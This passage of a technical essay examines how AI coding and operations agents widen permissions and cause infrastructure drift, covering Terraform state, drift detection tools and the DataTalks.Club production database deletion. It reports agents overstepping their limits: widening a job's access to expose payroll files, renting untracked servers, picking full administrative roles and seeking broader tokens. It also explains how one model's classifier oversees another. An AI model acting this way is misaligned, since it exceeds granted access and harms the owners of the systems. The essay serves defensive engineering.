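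Part of this is a sorting effect, because the "never" rules had already removed some of the actions people disliked most. But even counting actions blocked by "never" as refusals and those let through by "allow" as approvals, the rule-writers accepted 60% of the overreach. Yan didn't collect their reasons. They may have felt they had already done the careful thinking, or taken a prompt as a sign that their rules were working. Their earlier preferences also didn't predict their approvals well. Rule-writers got 56 prompts for actions they had said before the session should never happen, and they approved 24.

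The result has several limitations. No real money or messages were at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers later, without random assignment, though the gap was slightly larger (25.0 points) in the original randomised sample. A more basic problem is that "overreach" here means going beyond the assigned task, and someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it. All 31 rule-writers who got a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes, which seems more like accepting a helpful suggestion than losing control.

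The study also compared complete designs, with only four coarse categories, so finer rules might have worked better, and its participants were not engineers. Even so, the result gives good reason to doubt that an "ask" rule for permission changes would have prevented change 3. The engineer would have returned from the meeting to find a broken job and a request to approve a command meant to fix it. The engineer would probably have approved the request unless the prompt made clear that the command opened every folder.

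### Limiting access before the agent starts

The safer approach is to ensure that the dangerous request fails. The four common ways to do this all interfere with useful work to some extent.

**Least privilege** means giving an account only the access that its task requires. For the reporting job, that is read access to one new folder. This is hard to apply because someone has to know what the task requires before it starts, and nobody knew that the sales files had moved until the agent investigated. A tightly limited agent would have stopped at "access denied" and waited for the engineer. Anthropic similarly calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring.

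Agents that choose their own permissions make the same mistake as hurried engineers and choose broader access than the task needs. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it picked a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked it. Yan lists research systems that try to derive narrow permissions automatically. Progent, for example, generates rules for individual tools and their inputs, and MiniScope reconstructs the hierarchy of permissions that a service provider offers. Narrow permissions achieve little if the agent can also reach a file containing a broader token, since an agent that hits a limit may go looking for one.

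**Short-lived credentials** reduce the risk from forgotten tokens. If Crane's domain token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Railway now offers a way to connect agents in which the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, with no token left on the disk. But expiry doesn't limit what a credential can do while it is valid, and the deletion took only nine seconds. Permissions also remain after a credential expires, so the reporting job would keep its wildcard permission.

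Short-lived credentials cause problems mainly for long or unattended work. A credential that expires in the middle of a six-hour task can leave a change half-finished, and nobody is there to log in through a browser when a job starts at three in the morning. Renewing credentials automatically solves both problems, but the renewal service then holds the lasting authority, so the company has to protect that service instead.

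**A separate identity for the agent** means giving it its own account instead of the engineer's. If Kiro had worked from its own account with ordinary limits, the engineer's overly broad role would not have mattered. Separate accounts also let the company cut off a misbehaving agent without locking out the engineer, and tell afterwards which of them made a change.

Somebody has to create these accounts, decide what each may do and delete them later. A shared agent account can also end up with more access than any employee has. If it gets access to storage for a task on Monday, the sales database for another on Tuesday and the email system for a third on Wednesday, every agent that uses it on Thursday can reach all three. Giving each task its own account avoids this, but leaves more accounts to manage.

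**A ban on agents approving their own access** blocks the most direct way for an agent to widen its authority. Auto mode's default rules prevent an agent from modifying its own permission settings. A ban that narrow would not stop change 3, because the agent widened the *job's* access rather than its own. Since the agent also writes the job's code, it could make the job read or overwrite any folder. The ban therefore has to cover every account whose code or credentials the agent controls.

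Auto mode uses one Claude model to approve the actions of another, so the check may not be fully independent. Anthropic gives the approving model, a classifier, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue its way past a refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness brings in a person. This separates the two roles reasonably well, although models from the same company may miss the same problems.

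Under a strict ban, agents can no longer finish some ordinary jobs. Setting up a new service usually involves creating an account for it and granting that account access, which the ban forbids. Requiring a second person's approval, as Amazon now does for production access, also takes up that person's time and may cause the same fatigue as any other approval prompt.

The agent can still prepare the change. In the reporting example, it could have repaired the file names, written a request to let the job read the new sales folder, and stopped. The engineer would have come back to a report that still didn't run and a one-line permission change to approve.

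## Infrastructure as code: declared, recorded and actual state

An agent can leave a one-line permission change for approval only if the company keeps its permissions in a text file. Many companies do this as part of infrastructure as code, the practice that change 4 bypassed. A tool reads these files and creates or changes the real servers, networks and permissions to match.

### Why engineers describe infrastructure in files

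The practice began with single servers. Administrators wrote scripts to set them up, and then, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 11. Building Servers as Code* recounts, a tool called CFEngine let them describe the software and settings a server should have instead of the steps to install and configure them. The name "infrastructure as code" came later, between 2005 and 2010, at about the same time as cloud computing. Morris (2025), in *Infrastructure as Code*, connects the two by noting that a physical server took days or weeks to arrive, while a cloud server takes minutes or seconds, so a company can quickly end up with more servers than anyone can track. People who set up servers by typing commands or clicking through a web console also decide how to make each change as they go, so two servers that should be identical turn out different.

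The files give a supervisor one readable statement of what should exist. Version control records who changed it, when, and usually why. In the reporting example, the engineer could open the files, count the servers the company meant to have, and look up who last changed the job's permissions without logging in to anything.

Such files can also include an agent's own set-up. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform where an agent's prompt, model, tool connections and secrets are entries in infrastructure files, and each new agent starts from the current version. On a platform like this, change 2 could have been a proposed edit in a repository, and a colleague reviewing it might have asked why the agent needed the sales database.

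### The three states

The most widely used tool is Terraform, made by HashiCorp, with 62% of the market in 2025 according to a figure that Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) cite in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. Terraform calls each thing it can manage, such as a server, a disk or a permission, a *resource*. Three descriptions of a company's resources can exist side by side:

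- **Declared state** is what the infrastructure files say should exist.
- **Recorded state** is what Terraform's own state file says it created and manages.
- **Actual state** is what really exists and runs at the cloud provider.

Suppose the company declares a server for the reporting job:

```
resource "aws_instance" "report_server" {
  ami           = "ami-0a12b34c"
  instance_type = "t3.small"
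}
```

The first line gives the resource type (an Amazon server) and the company's name for it in its files. The other two settings are the disk image the server starts from and its size. When Terraform creates the server, Amazon assigns it an identifier such as `i-0d45e67f`. Terraform then records in the state file that `aws_instance.report_server` is `i-0d45e67f`, along with a copy of the server's settings.

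Terraform needs this record because the declaration doesn't contain Amazon's identifier, and Amazon doesn't use the company's name for the server. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes attached labels to the resources instead, but not every resource accepts labels. The record matters most for deletion, because once someone removes a server from the declaration, only the state file still connects Terraform to it.

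Actual state is the hardest of the three to read in full because the cloud has no central list of resources. A person or program has to query each service separately and, as Yang, Guan and colleagues point out, has to know that a server exists before querying its settings.

### Plan and apply

Suppose the reports have become slow, and the engineer changes `t3.small` to `t3.large` in the file. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* sets out what happens next:

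1. **Refresh.** Terraform looks up every resource in the state file at the cloud provider and updates its copy of the settings.
2. **Compare.** It compares the updated record with the files.
3. **Propose.** It lists what it would create, change or destroy to make the real resources match the files. This list is the plan.
4. **Apply.** When someone runs `terraform apply` and approves the plan, Terraform sends the requests to the cloud provider and records the results.

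In shortened form, the plan for the larger server looks like this:

```
~ aws_instance.report_server
    instance_type: "t3.small" -> "t3.large"

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Small edits can have large effects. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving a server on Microsoft's cloud from standard to "spot" pricing, a one-word edit that requires Terraform to destroy the server and create another. The plan is worth reading because it shows this in advance.

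The comparison is simple enough to write down. If *D* is the set of resources in the files and *R* is the set in the state file after the refresh, then:

- create = resources in *D* but not in *R*
- destroy = resources in *R* but not in *D*
- change = resources in both whose settings differ

Terraform reads actual state only during the refresh, which looks up only what is already in *R*. A separate command, `terraform destroy`, removes everything in *R*.

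People can skip some of these steps. The `-auto-approve` option applies a plan without asking anyone. The `-refresh=false` option skips looking up the actual state of each resource, so the plan compares the files with a record that may be out of date. HashiCorp says that larger customers use this option heavily because each lookup takes hundreds of milliseconds and cloud providers limit how many they accept. At 300 milliseconds each, looking up 5,000 resources ten at a time takes two and a half minutes.

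### Resources that never appear in a plan

Suppose the company has 40 declared resources, all recorded and running. In change 4, the agent rents a server with a typed command, which also creates a disk and a public network address. The company now has 43 resources. The next plan shows the message "No changes. Your infrastructure matches the configuration." An engineer could easily take this to mean that nothing extra is running.

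The table shows how the same 40 resources produce different plans. The recorded figures are those after the refresh.

| What happened | Declared | Recorded | Actual | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent rented a server by command | 40 | 40 | 43 | no changes |
| Someone deleted a declared server in the web console | 40 | 39 | 39 | 1 to create |
| An engineer removed a server from the files | 39 | 40 | 40 | 1 to destroy |
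| The state file went missing | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 to create |
| After the agent's command, someone ran `terraform destroy` | 40 | 40 | 43 | 40 to destroy, 3 left running |

A resource is *managed* if the state file has an entry for it, and *unmanaged* otherwise. HashiCorp's guide *Continuous validation* says that even its paid service for detecting configuration drift (a difference between declared and actual state) cannot find unmanaged resources that someone added entirely outside Terraform. The guide's example is a new user account, which is more worrying than a forgotten server because somebody could log in with it.

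Whether change 3 shows up in the next Terraform plan depends on how the agent made it. If the agent edited a permission rule that Terraform manages, the plan would show the wider rule and propose narrowing it again. If it attached a second rule instead, the plan would probably show nothing, even though the job would have gained the same access.

A resource is also "unmanaged" only relative to one state file. Large companies split their infrastructure into units, each with its own state file, so a server missing from one team's plan may be in another team's files. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this way of working as "incomplete within its boundary and blind beyond it." Before deleting the three extra resources, the engineer should find out whether someone else declared them.

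The paper also shows how this goes wrong when several agents work at once. Agent A wants to delete a server for good, while agent B wants to delete it and create a replacement. If B's deletion goes through first, A's fails, and A retries and eventually deletes B's replacement. The error message A receives does not show that another agent was using the server. Li and colleagues are building a system, CloudWeaver, that would keep a shared map of all the resources and check every request against it before the provider acts. It is an early design, so far tried on one set of requests to Microsoft's cloud.

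Terraform can now search for unmanaged resources, but someone has to run the search. HashiCorp's *Terraform search and import* describes the `terraform query` command, introduced in version 1.14. The user writes a query for each type of resource, and Terraform can generate the file entries needed to bring the results under management. HashiCorp's demonstration finds six servers by searching for a label that marks them as unmanaged. That search would miss a server an agent had forgotten, because the server won't have the label. A query for every running server would find it among the managed ones, but would miss an extra user account. According to HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk*, each query returns at most 100 results unless the user raises the limit, and queries work only for resource types that the provider's plug-in supports.

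Agents still have a reason to use commands, which take fewer steps than Terraform. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues compared prototype agents on server tasks in 2025. The command-line and Terraform agents completed every creation task, in an average of 1.6 and 2.0 steps respectively. For changes to existing servers, the command-line agent succeeded 67% of the time and the Terraform agent 33%, partly because the state didn't fit into the model's input. Each kind of task had only three examples, and the models were based on GPT-4, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The difference in steps will probably last, since using Terraform means writing a file and then applying it, while a command makes the change directly.

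### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website. By about 11 p.m., the agent had deleted the servers, network and database behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, the community he founded, including two and a half years of students' work. The community's free courses have drawn more than 100,000 sign-ups, and Grigorev teaches Terraform. He described the incident in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

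Grigorev wanted the new site to share the course platform's network, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it. He was working on a new laptop, and the Terraform state file was still on his old computer. With no record of the existing resources, Terraform planned to create everything again, as in the fourth row of the table above. The plan included about 100 resources, when he expected five or six. The agent was running without permission prompts and had created some of them by the time he stopped it.

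Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, using Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including the state file, from the old computer. He told the agent where to find the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the one for production. It then suggested `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish, and he let it go ahead.

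| Step | What Grigorev believed | What the agent did or wrote | A check that would have caught it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First apply | the state file was in shared online storage | applied the plan, and explained the empty record only when asked | reading the total, 100 instead of five or six, before applying |
| Archive | the clean-up was done, and the archive was only for comparison | put production's state file in the working folder | listing the contents of the state file |
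| Destroy | the command would remove only duplicates | wrote that Terraform had created the resources, so Terraform should remove them | reading the destroy plan, which would have included the database |
| Recovery | the 2 a.m. backup was safe | no part in this | testing a restore from a copy kept elsewhere |

The agent's reason for using `terraform destroy` was true and sounded sensible to Grigorev. But Terraform had also created the production resources, so the reason applied to them as much as to the duplicates.

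The restored state file was older, but it was a good record of production, which is why the command deleted production so effectively. A check that the file matched reality would have passed, even though it was the wrong record for cleaning up the duplicates. Any duplicates still running at that point were no longer in the file, so the command would have left them alone. It is therefore a little misleading to describe the file as outdated, as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* does, or to write that the set-up mistake had "confused the automation", as Nolan (2026) does in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*.

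The automated backups disappeared with the database. Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his Amazon bill, and Amazon's staff found a copy he couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

Both accounts come from Grigorev himself, and they differ in places. In the newsletter he tells the agent to use the command-line tool, while in the interview the agent offers to use it. The main sequence of events is the same in both. He blames himself rather than Claude, and he had little reason to exaggerate his own fault.

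Afterwards, he moved the state file to shared storage, so a new laptop no longer starts with an empty record. He turned on deletion protection for the database, both in Terraform and at Amazon. Every night, one program now exports a backup that neither the database nor Terraform controls, and another builds a test database from the latest automated backup and checks that the test database can answer a query. He also gave the new site its own Terraform project. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and instead reads each plan and runs it himself.

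Reading the plans would have been enough that night, but it relies on the same person staying careful, and Grigorev says he is still overconfident about his Terraform skills. The deletion protection and separate backups are more dependable because they work even if he approves a wrong change. He has kept both projects in one Amazon account to avoid extra administration, so an agent with broad credentials could still reach production by running a command. He accepts that risk for a one-person operation but says a team should use separate accounts.

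### A source of truth or a statement of intent?

Engineers often call their infrastructure files the "source of truth". Yang, Guan and colleagues point out that this assumes every change goes through the files. In interviews at a major cloud provider, they found that engineers bypass the files to fix an outage quickly, try out settings, or switch on extra logging while looking for a fault. Ellens (2026), in *Infrastructure is the Source of Truth*, complains that the industry now mistakes a useful representation of reality for reality itself.

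The phrase is partly justified. The next time someone applies the files, Terraform changes managed resources back to match, which can also undo an emergency repair that nobody added to the files.

But "truth" can mean several things here. The files record what the company has agreed should exist. The state file shows which resources Terraform will change or delete, which was what mattered at DataTalks.Club. Only the cloud provider can show what is running and costing money. HashiCorp itself calls the state file the "record of truth" when customers turn off the refresh. A supervisor should therefore treat the files as a statement of intent, and check with the provider wherever a mistake would do serious damage.

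Even when all three states match, the declared configuration may be a bad one. If the agent had written change 3, with its `sales-store/*` wildcard, into the files and someone had merged it, every later plan would report no changes even though the job could still overwrite the payroll folder.

A company can make the files match the actual state much more closely by restricting who can make changes without them. If only one automated account can change production, and that account applies only merged files, an agent can't add a server there by running a command. Grigorev mentions Atlantis, a tool that works this way, but thinks it would be excessive for someone who would be approving his own requests. It seems worthwhile for the retail company in the reporting example. The agent would still need somewhere to run tests on a month of sales, so the company could give it a separate cloud account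 with a spending limit, let it create anything there, and delete everything in the account each Friday.

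## Configuration drift: how it arises, how it is found and how it is repaired

Even a company that locks production down this tightly will usually keep an emergency route for whoever is on call, so sooner or later its infrastructure files will no longer match its real resources. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, cites a report by Firefly in which two-thirds of organisations had measurable drift every week. Firefly sells a tool for finding drift, so the figure may be an overestimate.

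### What counts as drift

Configuration drift covers any difference between declared and actual state, even one that someone had a good reason to create. Three other problems look similar but need different repairs:

- **A bug in the declaration.** The files themselves contain the wildcard `sales-store/*`. Declared and actual state agree, so a drift check finds nothing, and someone has to correct the files.
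- **A planned change in progress.** An engineer merges a change at noon and Terraform applies it at six. The two states differ for six hours, but the difference has a known cause and a known end. If the six o'clock run fails and nobody notices, it becomes drift.
- **A change in the agent's behaviour.** A vendor updates the model behind an agent, which then starts choosing broader permissions with the same prompt and settings. Restoring the settings would achieve nothing, because they never changed.

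An agent's configuration can drift too. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* gives the example of someone changing a safety setting during an incident. AWS recommends keeping prompts, safety settings and tool permissions in a versioned store and regularly comparing snapshots of the development, test and live environments. The company could find change 2, the new tool connection, through such a comparison, but only if it had first written down which connections its agents should have.

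Vendors and researchers define configuration drift differently. HashiCorp's *Health* uses the term only for outside changes that conflict with the files. It calls other outside changes "state drift", which HashiCorp's drift detection does not report. AWS notes that a resource made by hand has no template to compare it with. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) also counts faults that occur while a tool is creating something, such as a server that starts without its firewall rules although Terraform reports success. Under the definition used here, the rented server from change 4 is drift because the company means its files to list every server it runs.

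### What causes drift, and what agents add

Engineers told Yang, Guan and colleagues that they bypass the configuration files for emergency fixes, tuning and debugging. These changes cause lasting drift when nobody updates the files afterwards. An engineer who finds the right setting after 15 attempts, for example, has solved the problem and has little reason to open the repository and record the change.

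Partial failures cause drift even when no one bypasses the configuration files. If Terraform stops after 12 of 20 changes, the other eight resources keep their old settings while the files already describe the new ones. HashiCorp's paid service then pauses its drift checks until a run succeeds, so it doesn't detect this drift in the meantime.

Some drift is routine. Cloud providers automatically add servers when traffic rises and install minor database upgrades. Company policies can also correct resources automatically, for example by forcing a website to use encrypted connections.

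How much drift agents add has not been measured well, so these predictions are inferences. Emergency fixes will probably become more frequent. Microsoft sells an operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, that can restart services, add computing power and roll back deployments without asking, if the customer allows it. Such an agent can respond at night to an alert that an engineer might have left until morning. Tuning and debugging will probably increase even more, since an agent can try ten settings in the time a person takes to try one. Partial failures should also increase as more agents work on the same resources. Li and colleagues, for example, describe two agents deleting and recreating the same server.

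But agents also weaken engineers' main excuse for skipping the configuration files and causing drift, which is that finding the right place to edit takes longer than typing a command. An agent can find it in seconds, so one that has to finish every task by updating the files might leave less drift than the engineer it replaces.

### Divergence, convergence and congruence

Administrators were arguing about drift before cloud computing existed. Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, divide the ways of managing machines into three:

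- **Divergence:** machines move away from their intended configuration, because people and independent programs make changes that nobody can reproduce.
- **Convergence:** a tool checks selected parts of each machine against an intended version and corrects the parts that differ.
- **Congruence:** each machine fully matches a complete description, and the team can rebuild it from that description.

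They suggest quick ways to tell whether a team practises divergence, convergence or congruence. The first is to ask how the team changes live machines, how it adds the same change to the build for new machines, and how the change reaches machines that were switched off that day. Different answers suggest divergence. A team that can say it manages about 200 files is converging, since a disk contains far more files than that and the rest are unmanaged. A congruent team could rebuild its oldest and most complicated machine unattended in about an hour, restoring only the users' data from backup.

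By this classification, Terraform converges. It corrects the resources in its state file and ignores everything else in the account.

Traugott and Brown define congruence by what is on the disk rather than by the machine's behaviour, which nobody can describe completely. A difference that has no effect today may also break a change next year. For the same reasons, 40 passing tests could not distinguish the two rented machines described earlier.

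Their main argument is that the order of changes determines the result:

1. An administrative tool runs on the machine it is changing, so each change can affect how later ones work.
2. People can't reliably predict these effects by reading the commands, so they have to test.
3. A test only covers the conditions in which it ran.
4. A test result therefore carries over to a live machine only if that machine went through the same changes in the same order.

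Suppose a test machine and a live machine both need the PDF tool that switches `node` to another version, and a library that compiles itself for whichever version of `node` it finds. On the test machine, the agent installs the PDF tool first, so the library matches the new version. On the live machine, it installs the library first, and the library stops loading once the PDF tool switches `node`, although both machines received the same two packages. Traugott and Brown cite an analysis of Red Hat Linux packages which found that installation order could matter even when the packages declared no dependency on each other.

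The argument matters more for agents than it did for administrators following a checklist, because an agent given the same request twice may take different steps, or the same steps in a different order. So a machine that an agent set up interactively is hard to reproduce, even with the same agent.

Traugott and Brown go further and predict that repeating changes in the same order is always the cheapest way to keep machines identical. The support for this is weaker, because it comes from their own experience and a calculated cost curve. They also develop isconf, a tool that works this way. They accept that changes which don't affect each other can be made in any order, and that convergence tools are better at repairing a machine automatically. In *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, Burgess calls ordered control a myth, and says it is fragile because it depends on the state a machine starts in instead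 of the state it should end in. Burgess created CFEngine, the best-known convergence tool of the time, so both sides were defending their own software. The point about testing holds whichever side is right about cost.

### Rebuilding from a definition

Three later practices avoid most of the ordering problem.

A container image is a packaged set of files that a program builds by following a list of steps. The order of these steps still matters, but the build happens once, and every copy starts from the same result.

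A declarative package manager such as Nix builds each package from an exact list of inputs and stores it in its own folder, whose name includes a fingerprint of those inputs. Installing one version of `node` therefore does not alter programs that use another, so installation order mostly stops mattering. In *Thoughts on systems management methods*, Kauhaus discusses Traugott and Brown's paper alongside a hosting company's move to NixOS, a version of Linux built on Nix.

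Routine rebuilding means replacing machines on a schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong. If a company rebuilds every Sunday, an undeclared change to a machine lasts at most a week. Rebuilding also exposes hidden dependencies. If a reporting job depends on a package that an agent installed by hand, the job will fail on Monday morning, while people still remember the agent's work.

Rebuilding a machine is only as reliable as the definition it is built from. Traugott and Brown built machines correctly from a list of packages, but builds from the same list failed a few weeks later because the public servers by then carried newer versions. They recommend always specifying version numbers. Rebuilding also reproduces any mistake in the definition, and it doesn't cover a company's data or its cloud permissions.

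### Three ways of finding drift

A company can refresh the resources it already manages, scan the whole account, or read the provider's log of the requests it has received.

Terraform refreshes before each plan, but this misses unmanaged resources and any settings that the configuration files don't mention. HashiCorp gives the example of a security setting that someone changes by hand on a server. According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure-as-code tool, can't read back passwords and other secrets, so it compares the new value with the last one it deployed. If someone has replaced a database password by hand, the comparison won't reveal it.

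**Scanning** queries the provider for all existing resources, including those no file describes. AWS's *Start a resource scan with CloudFormation IaC generator* says that a full scan covers one account in one region and can take up to ten minutes per 1,000 resources, so scanning 20,000 resources could take more than three hours. Yang and colleagues note that frequent scans can exceed the provider's request limits. Someone must also compare the results with the files, because a scan doesn't show what should exist.

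**Reading the log** shows changes as they happen, whichever tool made them. Amazon's log, CloudTrail, keeps 90 days of history for each region by default, according to AWS. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that operations inside a resource, such as writing a file to a store, are logged only if the customer pays extra. By default, the log would therefore show the agent widening the storage permission but not the job overwriting last month's sales.

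| Change | Refresh | Scan | Log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits a setting that the files specify | found | found after comparison with the files | found |
| Someone edits a setting that the files leave out | missed | visible, but with nothing to compare it with | found |
| The agent rents a server | missed | found if the scan covers its region | found |
| The agent rents a server and deletes it between checks | missed | missed | found |
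| The job overwrites sales files | missed | missed | found only with extra logging |
| Someone adds a user inside the database | missed | missed | missed |
| An install script alters `node` on the laptop | missed | missed | missed |

The log does best, but it covers only the period for which records have been kept, and it lists requests rather than the resulting state, so a company still needs a scan to find out what exists today. The changes in the last two rows never pass through the cloud provider, so finding them requires a tool that inspects the database or the laptop itself.

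A check can also fail without anyone noticing. When Bhagvanthakur first ran the tool tfdrift on more than 150 Terraform projects in a test account, 80% of the scans failed because settings files were missing. A fix raised the success rate to 85%, which still left about one project in seven unchecked.

Even working checks can produce too many alerts. tfdrift ranks each difference by the kind of setting, with access rules at the top and labels at the bottom. In a trial with 62 deliberate changes, hiding the lower ranks cut the alerts to 17, a reduction of 73%. The remaining alerts covered seven of the eight security changes, which is 87.5%, though the paper gives 94%. The missed change altered the language version that a program ran on. The reduction depends heavily on the mix of changes, since 43 of the 62 were automatic scaling or edits to labels and descriptions.

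### NSync: working out what a change was for

After finding drift, someone has to either undo the change or add it to the files. NSync, the system that Yang and colleagues built, does the second job from the call log. In one of their test projects, the log for a typical change contained 281 requests, of which ten altered anything. NSync handles this in stages:

1. It discards requests that only read something, and keeps just the last success from each series of retries.
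2. A language model labels each remaining request as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment, and notes which resource it affected.
3. Fixed rules reduce the labels to their net effect. If someone created a server and adjusted it four times, only the creation remains. If someone attached a disk and then detached it, nothing remains.
4. An agent edits the infrastructure files to match, using the live settings.
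5. The agent compares the edited files with the cloud, reviews its own edits and tries again if differences remain.

The labelling needs a model because request names can be misleading. `RunInstances` sounds like it switches on an existing server but it creates a new one, while `CreateTags` usually changes something that already exists. The rules in stage 3 don't rely on the order of requests, because CloudTrail doesn't guarantee it. NSync also saves notes from successful repairs and uses them when it next works on the same project.

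Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 scenarios in five public Terraform projects of 47 to 1,930 resources each. Many scenarios came from Amazon's instructions for routine maintenance. NSync produced a correct patch on the first attempt 80% of the time, compared with 49% for an agent that used the same model with ordinary file and command tools. Given three attempts, the figures were 97% and 71%. Because the ordinary agent read Terraform's plans, which treat the files as correct, it sometimes concluded that applying the old files would solve the problem. Doing so would have undone the change it was supposed to record.

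All three agents in the study ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed, so an ordinary agent would probably do much better now. The scenarios were also simpler than real drift. The researchers made each change by deploying an altered set of Terraform files, which gave them a known right answer but also guaranteed that Terraform could express every change. The agents did not have to decide whether a change belonged in the files, because the correct answer was always to adopt it, and an agent that refused to write a dangerous open port into the files would have failed.

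### RIVA: checking with a second tool

NSync treats the cloud's reports as accurate. Abuzakuk and colleagues built RIVA for cases where a tool runs without an error but returns false information. In their example, a tool tests whether a machine is reachable by looking up its address in a fixed list. After a network change, that address belongs to another device, which responds, so the agent concludes that the original machine is healthy.

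RIVA uses two agents. One chooses a property to verify, such as whether a server is reachable, and the other finds a way to test it and runs the test. The first agent can't draw a conclusion until it has results from a set number of different tools, normally two. Running the same command again doesn't count. The idea is that two different tools are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

For the evaluation, the researchers made one of two tools return an empty answer, either the one that reads logs or the one that reads performance measurements. They compared RIVA with a single agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Both used the open model gpt-oss-120b.

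| Share of tasks solved | All tools correct | Log tool returns nothing | Measurement tool returns nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one tool per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tools | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tools | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the two kinds of failure, RIVA raises the success rate from 27.3% to 50.0%. But the single agent did almost as well with a broken tool (27.3%) as with working ones (28.0%), so RIVA had little damage to prevent. The figures show that a second check improves diagnosis generally, but they are weaker evidence that it protects against false answers. RIVA's two agents did no better than the single agent when they needed only one tool per property. This suggests that dividing the work between two agents was not the main reason for the improvement with working tools, although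 Abuzakuk and colleagues say it was.

When three tools were required, RIVA solved nothing because the test environment had no third way to check most properties, and the agents kept looking for one until they ran out of steps. A practical version would have to report a less certain conclusion instead of continuing to search.

RIVA's benchmark, AIOpsLab, tests fault diagnosis, such as finding which service has broken, but does not test comparing infrastructure files with a live system. The researchers call the benchmark too restrictive. An empty answer is also easier to distrust than a plausible wrong one, and newer models have surpassed gpt-oss-120b. The study is therefore best read as support for the sensible habit of confirming drift in a second way before repairing it.

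### When the undeclared change is a good fix

AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* describes a case in which a team's files give a program 128 megabytes of memory. During an outage, an engineer raises this to 512 in the web console, and the program recovers. Later, a developer unaware of this changes the files from 128 to 256. An ordinary CloudFormation preview compares the old and new files, so the developer's change appears to double the memory when it would actually halve it and might bring the outage back.

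In November 2025, AWS introduced previews that compare the last deployed value (128), the live value (512) and the proposed value (256). The developer can cancel, put 512 in the files and deploy again without altering the running program. If a deployment fails, CloudFormation restores the live values from just before it rather than those in the old files, so the emergency fix survives. But applying a preview also reverts other drift in the same group of resources, including on resources the developer didn't edit.

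The right answer can vary even among changes from one evening's work. In a Microsoft demonstration, Vineela-Suri (2026), in *Event-Driven IaC Operations with Azure SRE Agent*, describes an engineer who responds to a slow website by making three changes outside the files. The agent that investigates the next day recommends something different for each:

- The engineer added two labels. The agent says the team can remove them at any time.
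- The engineer allowed an outdated, weaker form of encryption while troubleshooting. The agent says to reverse this immediately, since it is a security risk and has nothing to do with the slowness.
- The engineer moved the site to a larger server, which raised the cost from about $13 to $73 a month. The agent says to keep it until someone fixes the slow code, because the smaller server would make the problem worse.

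A tool that ranked drift only by severity would have got the third case wrong, because the agent classed the larger server as the most serious of the three. The agent reached its recommendation by looking up the website's response times. However, this was a vendor's demonstration using a fault its staff had planted, and the agent already had instructions never to revert a change that was holding off an incident.

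Change 3 in the reporting example is harder to repair because only part of it is useful. Reverting it would break tomorrow's report, while adopting it would leave the payroll folder exposed. HashiCorp offers the same two options, overwriting the drift or updating the files to include it, but neither is right here. Someone should write a narrower rule into the files and apply it, so that the report still runs and the payroll folder is no longer exposed.

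A drift tool should by default ask a person what to do about a change, and leave the live system alone while it waits. Asking about everything would produce more prompts that people approve without reading, so there should be exceptions. The tool can ignore routine changes by the cloud provider. It can immediately reverse a few kinds of change, such as opening a private database to the internet, where a broken service is usually better than a leak. Each question also needs a deadline and a named person responsible for answering it, or emergency fixes will become permanent through neglect.

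Automatic reversal can also conflict with repairs made by agents. If a tool narrows the job's permission every night and an agent repairs the failed report every morning, the two will undo each other's work indefinitely, while each records a success.

### How automatic adoption makes a change official

Adopting drift looks safer than reverting it, because nothing in the live system changes. But it does change what the company treats as correct. Git-Ape's *Configuration Drift Detection Guide* describes an experimental tool for Microsoft's cloud that can copy live settings into the company's files. With the option `--auto-commit`, it also saves the edit to the repository's history. The guide warns against using it for production, and the tool keeps a backup and a log of what it accepted. Suppose the retail company ran something similar that also covered storage permissions:

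1. On Monday, the agent widens the job's permission with a command. Nobody reviews it.
2. That night, the drift tool finds the difference, writes `sales-store/*` into the files and commits the edit with the reason "keeps the sales report working".
3. On Tuesday, Terraform reports that the infrastructure matches the configuration, and the drift alert disappears.
4. On Wednesday, a colleague notices the wildcard in the web console and narrows it by hand. Now the *narrower* permission counts as drift, and if someone applies the files before the next check, Terraform restores the wildcard.
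5. A month later, the company builds a copy of the system for another country from the same files, and the copy has the wildcard too.

By Tuesday, the company's declared policy allows the reporting job to overwrite payroll files, although nobody decided that it should. The commit that records this rule has a date and a reason, so it looks more deliberate than the command it came from. An agent that later creates a similar job may copy the rule because it is the established pattern in the repository.

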